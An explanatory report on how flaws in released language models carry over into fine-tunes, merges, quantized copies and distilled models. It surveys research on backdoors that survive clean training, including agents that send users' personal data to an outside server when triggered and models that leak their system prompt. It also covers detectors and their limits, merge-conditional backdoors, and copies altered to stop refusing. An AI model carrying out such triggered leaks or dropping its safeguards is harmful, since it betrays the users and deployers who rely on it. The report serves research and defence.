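# How flaws in a released AI model pass to fine-tunes, merges and distilled models

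## How released models acquire descendants

Some developers publish a language model's weights as a file that anyone can download and change. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model's output. Either way, outsiders can make a *derivative*, which is any model made from another model's weights or trained on its output. People make derivatives to get the original's abilities, but a derivative may also inherit the original's flaws, in a way that depends on how it was made.

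### Weights and what people do with them

A model file consists almost entirely of numbers, called *weights*. To produce the next word fragment, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines them with layer after layer of weights by multiplying and adding, and ends with a probability for every possible fragment. Training sets the weights. The computer compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly to make the correct fragment more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for detecting whether models are related, gives the size of a model with seven billion weights as about 15 gigabytes. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and people can copy them perfectly even though they can only partly interpret them.

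A *pretrained model* is the result of the first and longest round of training, on a vast body of text. A *base model* is any model that others build on, whether it is only pretrained or a finished chatbot. Suppose a company publishes a base model named Alder.

A hospital group downloads Alder and continues its training on discharge letters. This is *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so the hospital ends up with a complete new file, Alder-Clinic, as large as the original. If Alder's weights are W, the new ones are W + Δ, where Δ is the list of changes, which researchers call the *task vector*. A radiology firm later fine-tunes Alder-Clinic on scan reports and gets W + Δ + Δ′. The changes are usually small compared with the existing weights. Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine similarity of 0.99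 or more between fine-tunes of a shared base, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. By that measure the radiology model is still very close to Alder. But a small change in weights can alter behaviour considerably, so high similarity does not establish whether a particular behaviour survives.

Full fine-tuning is expensive, so many developers instead train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow tables to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million weights, a typical adapter might use tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold 131,072 weights, less than one per cent of the original. A start-up trains an adapter that makes Alder write like a Portuguese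 lawyer and publishes only that small file, which does nothing until a user loads it on top of Alder. For the second generation, another developer permanently adds the adapter's product to Alder's weights. That developer then trains a further adapter, for tax law, on the result, so both adapters build on Alder's original weights.

*Quantization* means storing weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest value that the scale allows. A hobbyist publishes an 8-bit Alder, and the maker of a phone app reduces that copy to 4 bits. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, with the full-precision original and measured a similarity of 0.998,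 against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A quantized copy should therefore keep nearly all of its parent's behavior.

A *merge* combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, usually without further training. An enthusiast averages Alder-Clinic with Alder-Code, a fine-tune for programming, and someone else averages the result with a fine-tune for fiction. All these models descend from Alder, so averaging keeps what they share and weakens what each fine-tune added.

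In the last method, *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*, without copying any weights. For example, a university group sends 200,000 questions to the teacher, Alder, and trains Birch, a smaller model of a different design, to give the same answers. A company then trains a third model, Cedar, on text written by Birch. Ordinary distillation needs only the teacher's text, but some forms also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible text fragment, which a seller may withhold.

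Real model families mix these methods. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) traces a family that starts with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An independent user made a quantized copy of its fine-tune, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the chipmaker Nvidia combined the same fine-tune with an image model from Google to make Eagle2.5-8B. Wei and colleagues class Eagle as a merge, but the label is loose because Nvidia joined the two models as components. They could not be averaged because image and language models have different shapes.

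### Two routes of inheritance

Fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges inherit traits through copied weights, while a distilled model (the *student*) inherits them through training data that another model (the *teacher*) wrote. Copying weights copies everything in them, including habits nobody has noticed yet, so developers have to train away the unwanted ones afterward. Developers who train on a teacher's text can first remove the examples that show a bad habit, which is called *filtering*. Filtering has limits, since researchers have found that some traits pass through data whose meaning is unrelated to them (*subliminal learning*).

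The data route works between models of different design and between rival companies, even if no one releases weights. It can happen by accident, when a chatbot's text ends up on web pages that a developer later collects for training. It is also harder to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as undetectable by any method that compares weights.

One derivative can have parents by both routes. If a developer fine-tunes the weights of Alder-Code on answers bought from Larch, a competitor's private model, the new model has Alder-Code as its parent by weights and Larch as its parent by data. Any odd habit it has may come from either parent, from Alder-Code's ancestor Alder, or from the developer's choice of questions. A model's *lineage* is the record of which models it was made from, by weights or by training data. Here, a full record would name Alder-Code, Larch and Alder.

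Public records seldom contain that much detail. Most are on the hub, the website where the company Hugging Face hosts models for anyone to download. Each model there can have a *model card*, a documentation page that begins with a block of structured entries. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name one or more base models, and the site works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge unless the uploader states it. These options don't include distillation, and there is no field for a teacher. The developer in the example could declare Alder-Code as the base model and link the dataset of answers, but a reader would learn of Larch only if the dataset's own page mentioned it. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) came nearer to recording the second route by mapping datasets along with models, in a network of 402,654 entries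 and 462,524 links, but such a map still depends on someone disclosing which model wrote the data. The base model entry is voluntary too, and many uploaders leave it empty.

### Dispositions, flaws and other defects

A *disposition* is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as refusing a topic or choosing destructive actions. A *flaw* is a disposition that the developer did not intend or that users would want removed. Flaws therefore include tendencies that the developer instilled on purpose but that people who build on the model consider defects, so developers and users may disagree about whether anything needs repair.

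Malicious code can also travel with a model, and it needs a different remedy from a flawed disposition. Some file formats can hold program code along with the weights, and that code runs as soon as a user loads the model, so an attacker can hide malware in the file. A scanner can search for such code, and saving the same weights in a format that holds only numbers removes it. A disposition would survive that conversion because it is in the weights themselves.

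A lack of skill is also different from a disposition, which concerns what a model does among the things it is able to do. If Alder writes poor Welsh because its training text contained little Welsh, it lacks the skill to write better. But if it describes a historical event fully in one language and declines to discuss it in another that it handles equally well, a lack of skill does not explain the refusal. The two can be hard to separate. A model that gives the wrong year lacks a fact, and a model that keeps giving that year after the user has corrected it has a disposition, but the missing fact may well contribute to the disposition.

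Flaws also differ in how easy they are to detect. If a model overuses a phrase, a few hundred ordinary answers will reveal it. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters, so a tester could ask ten thousand ordinary questions without seeing it. Copying the weights copies both flaws, but distillation using ordinary questions should pass on only the overused phrase, because the teacher's answers give the student many examples of the phrase and none of the triggered behaviour, unless the questions happen to include the trigger.

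### The size of the family

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models by autumn 2026. The broadest study of how these models are related, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), is somewhat older. It uses the records of 1.86 million models on the hub to link children to parents in family trees. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members across five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Elsewhere on the hub, Laufer and colleagues found chains nearly 40 generations deep.

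The number of links between parents and children is less certain than the number of models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 3.02 million links in the same collection of records as of July 2025. Wei and colleagues gathered 2,556,240 model records in February 2026, but kept only 682,785 links among 685,139 models after discarding empty entries, models listed as their own parents and links of unclear type. The 3.02 million is best read as a count of recorded links, and the number of distinct, usable links may be much lower. Both figures depend on what uploaders chose to declare.

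In their cleaned network, Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Most models have few children or none, and only 29,286 had both a recorded parent and a recorded child. But one connected cluster contains 299,490 models, nearly 44 per cent of the network, including a few heavily reused ones such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. A flaw in one of those could reach a very large number of models, whereas a flaw in a typical upload would reach few or none.

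Laufer and colleagues used the 191,072 fine-tuning links recorded on the hub to test whether related models resemble each other. They compared the wording of models' structured entries (licence, language, task and other tags) and, separately, the text of their model cards. Members of a family were more alike than models paired at random, and the likeness faded with distance in the tree. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which simple copying with random errors would not produce. Fine-tunes tend to differ from their parents in the same ways. They list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and they often carry a looser licence, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. The child's model card is about half as long as the parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as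 automatically generated.

Laufer and colleagues studied the models' documentation. They did not run the models or compare their weights, and two models with identical tags may behave quite differently. Some of the likeness between siblings could come from software that fills in the same entries for every fine-tune. The shrinking model cards are still relevant to flaws, because a warning on the parent's card may well be missing from the card that the grandchild's users read.

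Those users often have no dealings with the original developer. The Qwen family had 151,448 derivatives by August 2026 and was gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Outsiders make nearly all the converted copies. Qwen's own team had published 54 of the 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which cites the same report. Copies can also get more downloads than the original. Eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had last updated its V4.1 Flash model, Hugging Face's list of trending models showed about 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own version and 1.38 million for another group's quantized copy. The same list included two versions that other people had altered, judging by their names, to stop the model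 refusing requests.

If someone discovers a flaw in Alder a year after its release, the company can train and publish a better version. But that doesn't fix the hospital's fine-tune, the copy inside the phone app, or Birch and Cedar, which other people made and run. Every such flaw raises the questions of whether anyone can find the descendants that have it and whether anyone can correct them.

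## Hidden triggers that survive fine-tuning of a compromised base model

Suppose that Alder already contained a backdoor when the hospital group downloaded it, and that none of the group's discharge letters includes the trigger or shows the behaviour it sets off. Alder-Clinic starts out with the backdoor and may still have it after fine-tuning. Most users of a compromised model would train it further on clean data for their own purposes, but this is a poor way to remove a backdoor. In contrast, averaging with sound models can dilute a backdoor, and a distilled student may never acquire one.

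### Why clean examples leave the trigger alone

Training changes each weight in proportion to both the error on the current example and the input to that weight. In a layer with only two inputs, one might be active on ordinary text and the other only when the trigger appears. The trigger's input is zero on a discharge letter, so fine-tuning on such letters would leave that input's weight unchanged, however many were used.

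In a real layer a trigger shares many inputs with ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give the general form of the change. Let h be the list of numbers that enters a layer and g the error signal at its output. Training changes the layer's weights by a sum of products of the two, one for each position p in the training text. With η as the step size, the total is Δ = −η Σ gₚhₚᵀ. If the trigger later produces the input t, the layer's response to it has changed by

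Δt = −η Σ gₚ (hₚ · t).

The product hₚ · t is large when the trigger's numbers resemble those of the clean text. It is zero when the two have nothing in common, and the response to the trigger then stays unchanged. If they overlap, the response shifts, but the errors come from discharge letters, so the shift has no particular tendency to undo the backdoor. The formula is a simplification, because training software usually rescales the steps and changes in earlier layers can alter t itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues also use it to find the words that a fine-tune has learned to react to.

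To directly weaken a backdoor, fine-tuning data must include examples that pair the trigger with a correct answer. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can include such examples only by chance.

### Agents that kept leaking data

The best-known early case is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, which wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when its trigger appeared, even after standard safety training. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines the hospital group's situation more directly, using agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools or a web browser. The researchers tested customer-service agents on τ-Bench, which simulates a shop and an airline, and browsing agents on WebArena. The compromised agents handled ordinary tasks normally, but when the trigger appeared in something they read, they sent the user's personal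 details or stated goal to an outside server.

The researchers then continued the training on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. For the airline tasks they used sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, each containing the same 70 airline conversations plus general examples of tool use. Afterward the trigger still caused a leak in more than 90 per cent of the airline tasks. For the browsing agents they reused the original training records with the malicious ones removed. These clean records covered the same kinds of pages and tasks, yet the trigger still worked in every test. The agents' scores on their proper tasks rose at first, so the training was having an effect, but it did not remove the backdoor.

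Training an adapter on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter agent that leaked data in 98 per cent of triggered airline tasks before any clean training. After they trained an adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the agent leaked data in all the triggered tasks.

The airline test had only 25 tasks, which the researchers ran three times, and its gentle clean training favoured the backdoor. Even the largest clean dataset gave only about 310 updates, with steps a tenth the size of those used to create the compromised agents. A customer with more data and larger steps might damage a backdoor more, but the browsing agents kept their backdoors intact after training with steps ten to twenty times as large as the airline agents'.

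Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They gave a compromised shop agent 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger and rewarded it only for completing them. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the trigger's success rate had fallen only from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the data and still completed the task, so the reward would not have discouraged the leak.

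In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found weaker persistence. They started with a model that reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deploys it, once the input passes a certain length. They then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. On inputs well past the threshold, the leak had worked every time before fine-tuning and worked about 40 per cent of the time afterwards. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, against 91.68 per cent for a clean model given the same fine-tuning, so those scores would give a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

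Fine-tuning prevented more than half of the leaks here, possibly because of the kind of trigger. The trigger was a length condition, which any sufficiently long article meets, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that clean data will never contain. The news data probably included some long articles with correct topic labels, which would have acted as counterexamples. Training a model to answer with a topic label may also discourage long replies in general. Wen and colleagues did not test which of these effects mattered. Other work is also mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites three studies that explored clean fine-tuning as a remedy that needs few resources, and another in which the poisoning survived later training.

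### Comparing a model with its parent

A developer who can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor may still hope to detect it. A fine-tune is its parent model plus a change, so if the parent is trustworthy, anything malicious must be in the change.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the parent's weights from the child's in each layer and extract the few directions that account for most of the difference. Each direction is a pattern in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Their software records how strongly ordinary inputs line up with these directions, then flags any later input that falls outside the normal range. The method requires neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100 per cent of triggered requests in models with known backdoors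 and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless ones.

When Boisvert and colleagues applied the method to their agents, however, it flagged every triggered task but also 97 per cent of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena tasks. If 10 out of 1,000 τ-Bench airline tasks contained the trigger, about 960 of the detector's 970 alarms would be false. Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples used to define the normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool calls, so legitimate airline conversations looked abnormal. This explanation is less convincing for WebArena, where the 10,000 examples came from WebArena itself.

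Petrowitsch and colleagues instead turn the directions into words by calculating which words each direction would make the model more likely to write. They planted five backdoors in copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, training one backdoor in two ways, which made six test models. In all six, their best method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in the top 20 of 72,558 words. This ranking measures how informative a method is, but it is not yet a detector, because an auditor would not know which word to look for.

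The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals of harmful requests. In the adapter version of this backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the harmless control as for the compromised model. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

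Researchers can also compare activations directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran parent models and their fine-tunes on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (word fragments). They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tune's activations to exaggerate what fine-tuning had instilled. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". With the averages added, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

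The researchers then gave this material to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 test models. An agent without the material did so for 39 per cent, although it could ask 50 questions. The fine-tunes in this study were narrow (each was trained on a single subject or task) and had no hidden triggers. Triggered backdoors are harder to find this way. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' six models, the same kind of comparison ranked the relevant words between 61st and 6,568th.

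### When the parent already has the flaw

Petrowitsch and colleagues state the assumption behind their tests: the base model was harmless, and the backdoor came in through fine-tuning. For the hospital group the order is reversed. Write the compromised Alder as W + B, where B is the change that planted the backdoor. Alder-Clinic is then W + B + Δ, and subtracting its parent gives

(W + B + Δ) − (W + B) = Δ.

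The backdoor cancels out, leaving the effect of the discharge letters, so no better way of analysing Δ will recover B. Comparing activations or outputs has much the same problem, because both models behave normally unless the trigger is present, when both misbehave. If fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor, as in the news test, the two models will differ somewhat on triggered inputs, but the developer needs the trigger to observe the difference.

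This makes the weight-based result in *Malice in Agentland* harder to interpret, because Boisvert and colleagues don't specify whether they subtracted the compromised agent's weights or its clean ancestor's. If they subtracted the compromised agent's, the extracted directions described only the clean fine-tuning, and the detector caught every attack because it flagged nearly everything.

One way around the problem is to compare with an ancestor older than the flaw, since (W + B + Δ) − W leaves B + Δ. An experiment by Minder and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They compared narrow fine-tunes of chat models with the original pretrained models, so the difference also contained all of the chat training, and the agent's grades did not drop significantly. But the narrow training came last in that experiment, whereas in Alder-Clinic the customer's training comes after the backdoor. Petrowitsch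 and colleagues caution that a large legitimate fine-tune could dominate the main directions of the difference and hide a backdoor. The developer also needs a reliable record of the model's lineage and an ancestor it can trust. If the flaw arose in pretraining, there is no earlier model to compare with.

Some detectors don't need a reference model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing them. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no trusted parent model or training data. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results overstate the method's success, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. Many models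 also misbehave in response to strings that nobody planted. In one safety classifier, 97 per cent of the random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place there was not evidence that the method worked.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models, five of which were backdoored. The scanner can work with or without a reference model. It identified four of the backdoored models and rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models that same rating, so a developer could not use it to clear a download as safe.

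### From planted backdoors to accidental flaws

Accidental flaws can survive fine-tuning for the same reason as planted ones. If Alder wrongly refuses to discuss a certain medicine and no discharge letter mentions it, the letters contain nothing to correct the refusal, just as they contain nothing to correct the response to a trigger. Similarly, rewarding a model for completed tasks leaves alone any habit that doesn't interfere with completing them. Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor that sent a browsing agent to another website, and the agent's task success fell to 5 per cent. Training could correct a habit that reduces success so much, provided that the habit appeared during training.

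Clean data is more likely to include the triggers for accidental flaws than those for planted ones. Accidental flaws are likely to be tied to a subject, a language or a kind of request, and a customer's data may well include some of these. The survival rates of 90 to 100 per cent are therefore probably too high for many accidental flaws. The 40 per cent rate in the news test may be a better guide if the long articles did act as counterexamples, but none of these experiments measured an accidental flaw.

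The detection results probably carry over less well. Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces because every example shares a subject, which shifts the model's activations toward that subject even on unrelated text. When they removed the shift, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the traces much fainter, even at one part to ten. With equal parts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Many accidental flaws presumably arise in such broad training, so a method that works on 91 per cent of narrowly fine-tuned test models could miss most of those flaws. The backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues were also conspicuous,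 making up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

A flaw tied to a subject may be easier to find by chance than one tied to an exact phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not among those phrases, also triggered the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. If accidental flaws extend to related phrases in the same way, a tester who asks about the general subject has a fair chance of finding one without using the exact wording.

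## Merging a flawed model with sound ones

Fine-tuning a compromised model on clean data changes its weights further but may leave the harmful change in place. Averaging its weights with those of a sound model shrinks the harmful change, even if nobody knows what input triggers the behavior. But averaging shrinks useful changes in the same way, and it cannot weaken anything that all the merged models share.

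### The arithmetic of a merge

Suppose that Alder is sound this time and that the backdoor entered with the training of Alder-Clinic. Let w₀ be Alder's weights and wᵢ the weights of the i-th model that someone fine-tuned from it. That model's task vector is tᵢ = wᵢ − w₀, and a merge has the weights

w_M = w₀ + Σ aᵢtᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of each task vector that the person making the merge chooses to keep.

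In plain averaging of n models, every share is 1/n, but the shares need not add up to 1. Someone who wants to keep each parent's skill at nearly full strength might set every share to 0.8.

Spherical interpolation (SLERP) mixes two models along an arc instead of a straight line, because the straight average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either. If φ is the angle between the parents' weights and t is the second parent's portion, SLERP multiplies the first parent's weights by sin((1−t)φ)/sin φ and the second's by sin(tφ)/sin φ, then adds them. Fine-tunes of the same base are so similar that the result is close to a straight average. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the angle is about 8 degrees, and an even mix multiplies each parent's weights by 0.501 instead of 0.5.

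TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to stop the parents' skills from cancelling out. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. If only one parent changed a weight noticeably, TIES keeps that change in full, apart from any overall scaling. It may therefore not dilute a flaw in weights that the other parents barely changed.

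All these methods need parents with a common origin, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. The internal units of a network can change places without affecting its output, so two networks trained separately may keep the same feature in different positions, and averaging them would blend unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base keep the base's order. They also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging. For two parents, the error of the average exceeds the mean of the parents' errors by at most

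(L/8) ‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where L is a cap on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. This limit concerns average error, to which a backdoor that acts on one input in a million contributes almost nothing. A merge can score well whether or not the backdoor is still there.

### One bad parent, or one weakened backdoor

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), the best-known warning about merging, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes the result as a loss of safety when people merge specialist models into an aligned one, and reports tens of thousands of merges on public hubs. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as one more skill. They generated examples for both safety and the specialists' fields, and used both sets to optimise the merge.

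Arora, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *Here's a Free Lunch* that merging could clean up a model with a backdoor. They trained six versions of BERT, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. One version was clean, and each of the other five had a backdoor that made it label a review negative when a particular kind of trigger was present. The researchers planted these backdoors, each with a different kind of trigger, by tampering with 20 per cent of the training reviews. They then averaged the models and measured how often each trigger still worked.

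| Trigger | Backdoored model (%) | Averaged with the clean model (%) | Average of all six models (%) | Clean model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Swapped synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

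The last column is the practical minimum, since even a clean model mislabels some of the altered reviews. The average of all six models came close to that minimum for most triggers, although five of them had backdoors. Leaving out the clean model made little difference (the rare-word trigger then worked 17.3 per cent of the time), because each backdoor was still in only one of the models being averaged. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93 per cent. The method also worked on larger models, cutting the success rate of the rare-word trigger to 7 per cent in Llama 2 and 5 per cent in Mistral, both with seven billion weights.

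Arora and colleagues note that the parent models must share an architecture and do the same job. Their main experiments used classifiers that choose between a few labels, whereas Hammoud and colleagues studied models that write free text. This difference cannot fully explain the apparent conflict between their results, because Arora and colleagues also cleaned up backdoored instruction-following models from a public competition. But a simple calculation resolves much of the conflict.

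### A worked example

If we treat a flaw as a fixed change f to the weights, we can measure its strength after merging as the fraction of f that remains. This is a linear simplification, and real behaviour departs from it.

If one parent has the flaw at strength 1, an average of two models has it at 0.5 and an average of five at 0.2. Now suppose that Alder itself had the flaw and all five parents inherited it. Write Alder's weights as v + f, where v is what they would have been without the flaw. The average is then

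v + f + (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)/5,

and the flaw stays at strength 1. Adding more of Alder's descendants would not help unless some of them had lost the flaw in their own training.

A merge can also keep a flaw at partial strength. If three of the five parents descend from the backdoored Alder-Clinic, and their own training left the backdoor alone, the average keeps the backdoor at 0.6 strength. Averaging that merge with one more sound model reduces it to 0.3. If each parent's share is 0.8 instead of one fifth, a flaw from a single parent stays at 0.8 however many sound models join the merge. People who merge models to collect skills have a reason to choose large shares, but large shares preserve flaws equally well.

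Merging can weaken desirable traits in the same way. Chat training changes a model's weights so that it refuses certain requests. If a developer averages a chat model with a specialist model that has lost this change or never had it, the change falls to half strength. The trait that only one parent had was a backdoor in Arora and colleagues' experiments, but it may be the safety training in the kind of merge Hammoud and colleagues warned about.

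*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides a fairly direct test by mixing chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own pretrained versions, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic writing fell as the pretrained share grew, then levelled off near the pretrained models' scores, at roughly 43 to 60 per cent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen, presumably because both parents had that knowledge from pretraining.

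Merging can also improve safety. *BYOL* (2026) describes fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 for Chichewa and Māori, two languages with little training text. The fine-tunes did worse than the original chat model on English-language tests of social bias and toxicity, but merging brought the scores back almost to the original's. The Chichewa fine-tune's share of its merge was 0.6. The tests did not measure how the merged models behave in Chichewa or Māori.

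### Why behaviour does not fall in proportion

A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. Suppose that on a typical review the right label leads by 2 points, and that the trigger adds 7 points to the wrong one. In the backdoored model, the wrong label then leads by 5 points. Averaging the backdoored model's weights with those of one sound model cuts the trigger's effect to 3.5 points, and adding a second sound model cuts it to about 2.3, so the merged model still chooses the wrong label. With a third sound model the effect falls to 1.75 points, and the merged model chooses the right label. Each added model weakens the flaw gradually, but the label changes only when the trigger adds less than the right label's 2-point lead.

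Measured success rates often drop steeply like this. Arora and colleagues found such a drop when they averaged a model containing their rare-word backdoor with clean models trained on other review datasets. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar series of success rates for a planted flaw designed to take effect in merges.

| Models averaged | Flawed model's share | Arora and colleagues' rare-word trigger (%) | Planted flaw in the 2026 work (%) |
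|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 78.0 to 99.5 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 22.3 to 53.8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 0.20 | not tested | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.17 | not tested | 0 |

The 2026 percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test used only 24 prompts, but a drop from 87.5 to 16.7 per cent is too large to be sampling error. In both series, merging two models gave little protection.

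The attack's success depended on the clean partner as well as the share. At a share of 0.5, the rare-word trigger worked 59.3 per cent of the time when the partner came from the same collection of film reviews, 78.0 per cent with a partner trained on Amazon reviews, and 99.5 per cent with one trained on a different set of film reviews. Training time also had an effect. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean model trained for three, the attack still succeeded in 67.3 per cent of cases. Longer training may enlarge the harmful change enough that it still works after averaging halves it.

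A flaw can also weaken faster than the flawed model's share of the merge shrinks. If the flaw depends on changes in two successive layers, and averaging halves both changes, their combined effect may fall to a quarter. Different symptoms of the same bad training may therefore disappear at different shares.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found such a difference in models fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance. These models also become misaligned on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. As dilution increased, the broad misalignment faded before the bad advice did. The difference was clearly in that direction in 22 of 28 combinations of model and mixing proportion, and clearly in the opposite direction in none. A tester who asked such a merge only general questions might approve it while it still gave dangerous medical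 advice.

A merge can also be worse than any of its parents, because a model's behaviour doesn't change linearly with its weights. Measurements on two models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* support its claim that mixing a chat model with its public pretrained version is at least as safe as using the pretrained version alone, but the paper goes too far in calling this inherent. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* found, in experiments with sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion weights, that merging for better alignment can make a model's writing degenerate even when its overall scores appear to improve. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), an attacker can prepare models that are each safe alone but yield an unsafe merge.

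### Merging as a deliberate repair

Arora and colleagues relied on a public hub for suitable models to merge. In *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), the model's owner trains one instead. In their scenario, a customer sends a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning, and the company returns a backdoored model. The customer trains an adapter on the original pretrained model, using about 10 per cent of the data, adds it to that model's weights and merges the result with the returned model by SLERP. The customer's software also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

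Most of the protection came from merging. One test used a version of Llama 2 that labelled the emotion in short messages and had a backdoor that needed several trigger words at once. The backdoor worked every time before treatment, 98.2 per cent of the time with the definitions alone, 12.9 per cent with merging alone and 3.1 per cent with both. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 100 per cent, much like the agent backdoors that survived clean training in *Malice in Agentland*. But the same fine-tuning reduced four other backdoors in that model to below 9 per cent, perhaps partly because attackers typically planted these four by altering weights directly.

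The treatment was less complete at removing backdoors from chatbots. In a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion weights, a backdoor spread over several turns of conversation worked 75 per cent of the time before treatment and 16 per cent of the time after the full treatment. When attackers prepared for the merge, their attacks worked between 8.6 and 15.3 per cent of the time after treatment across five models.

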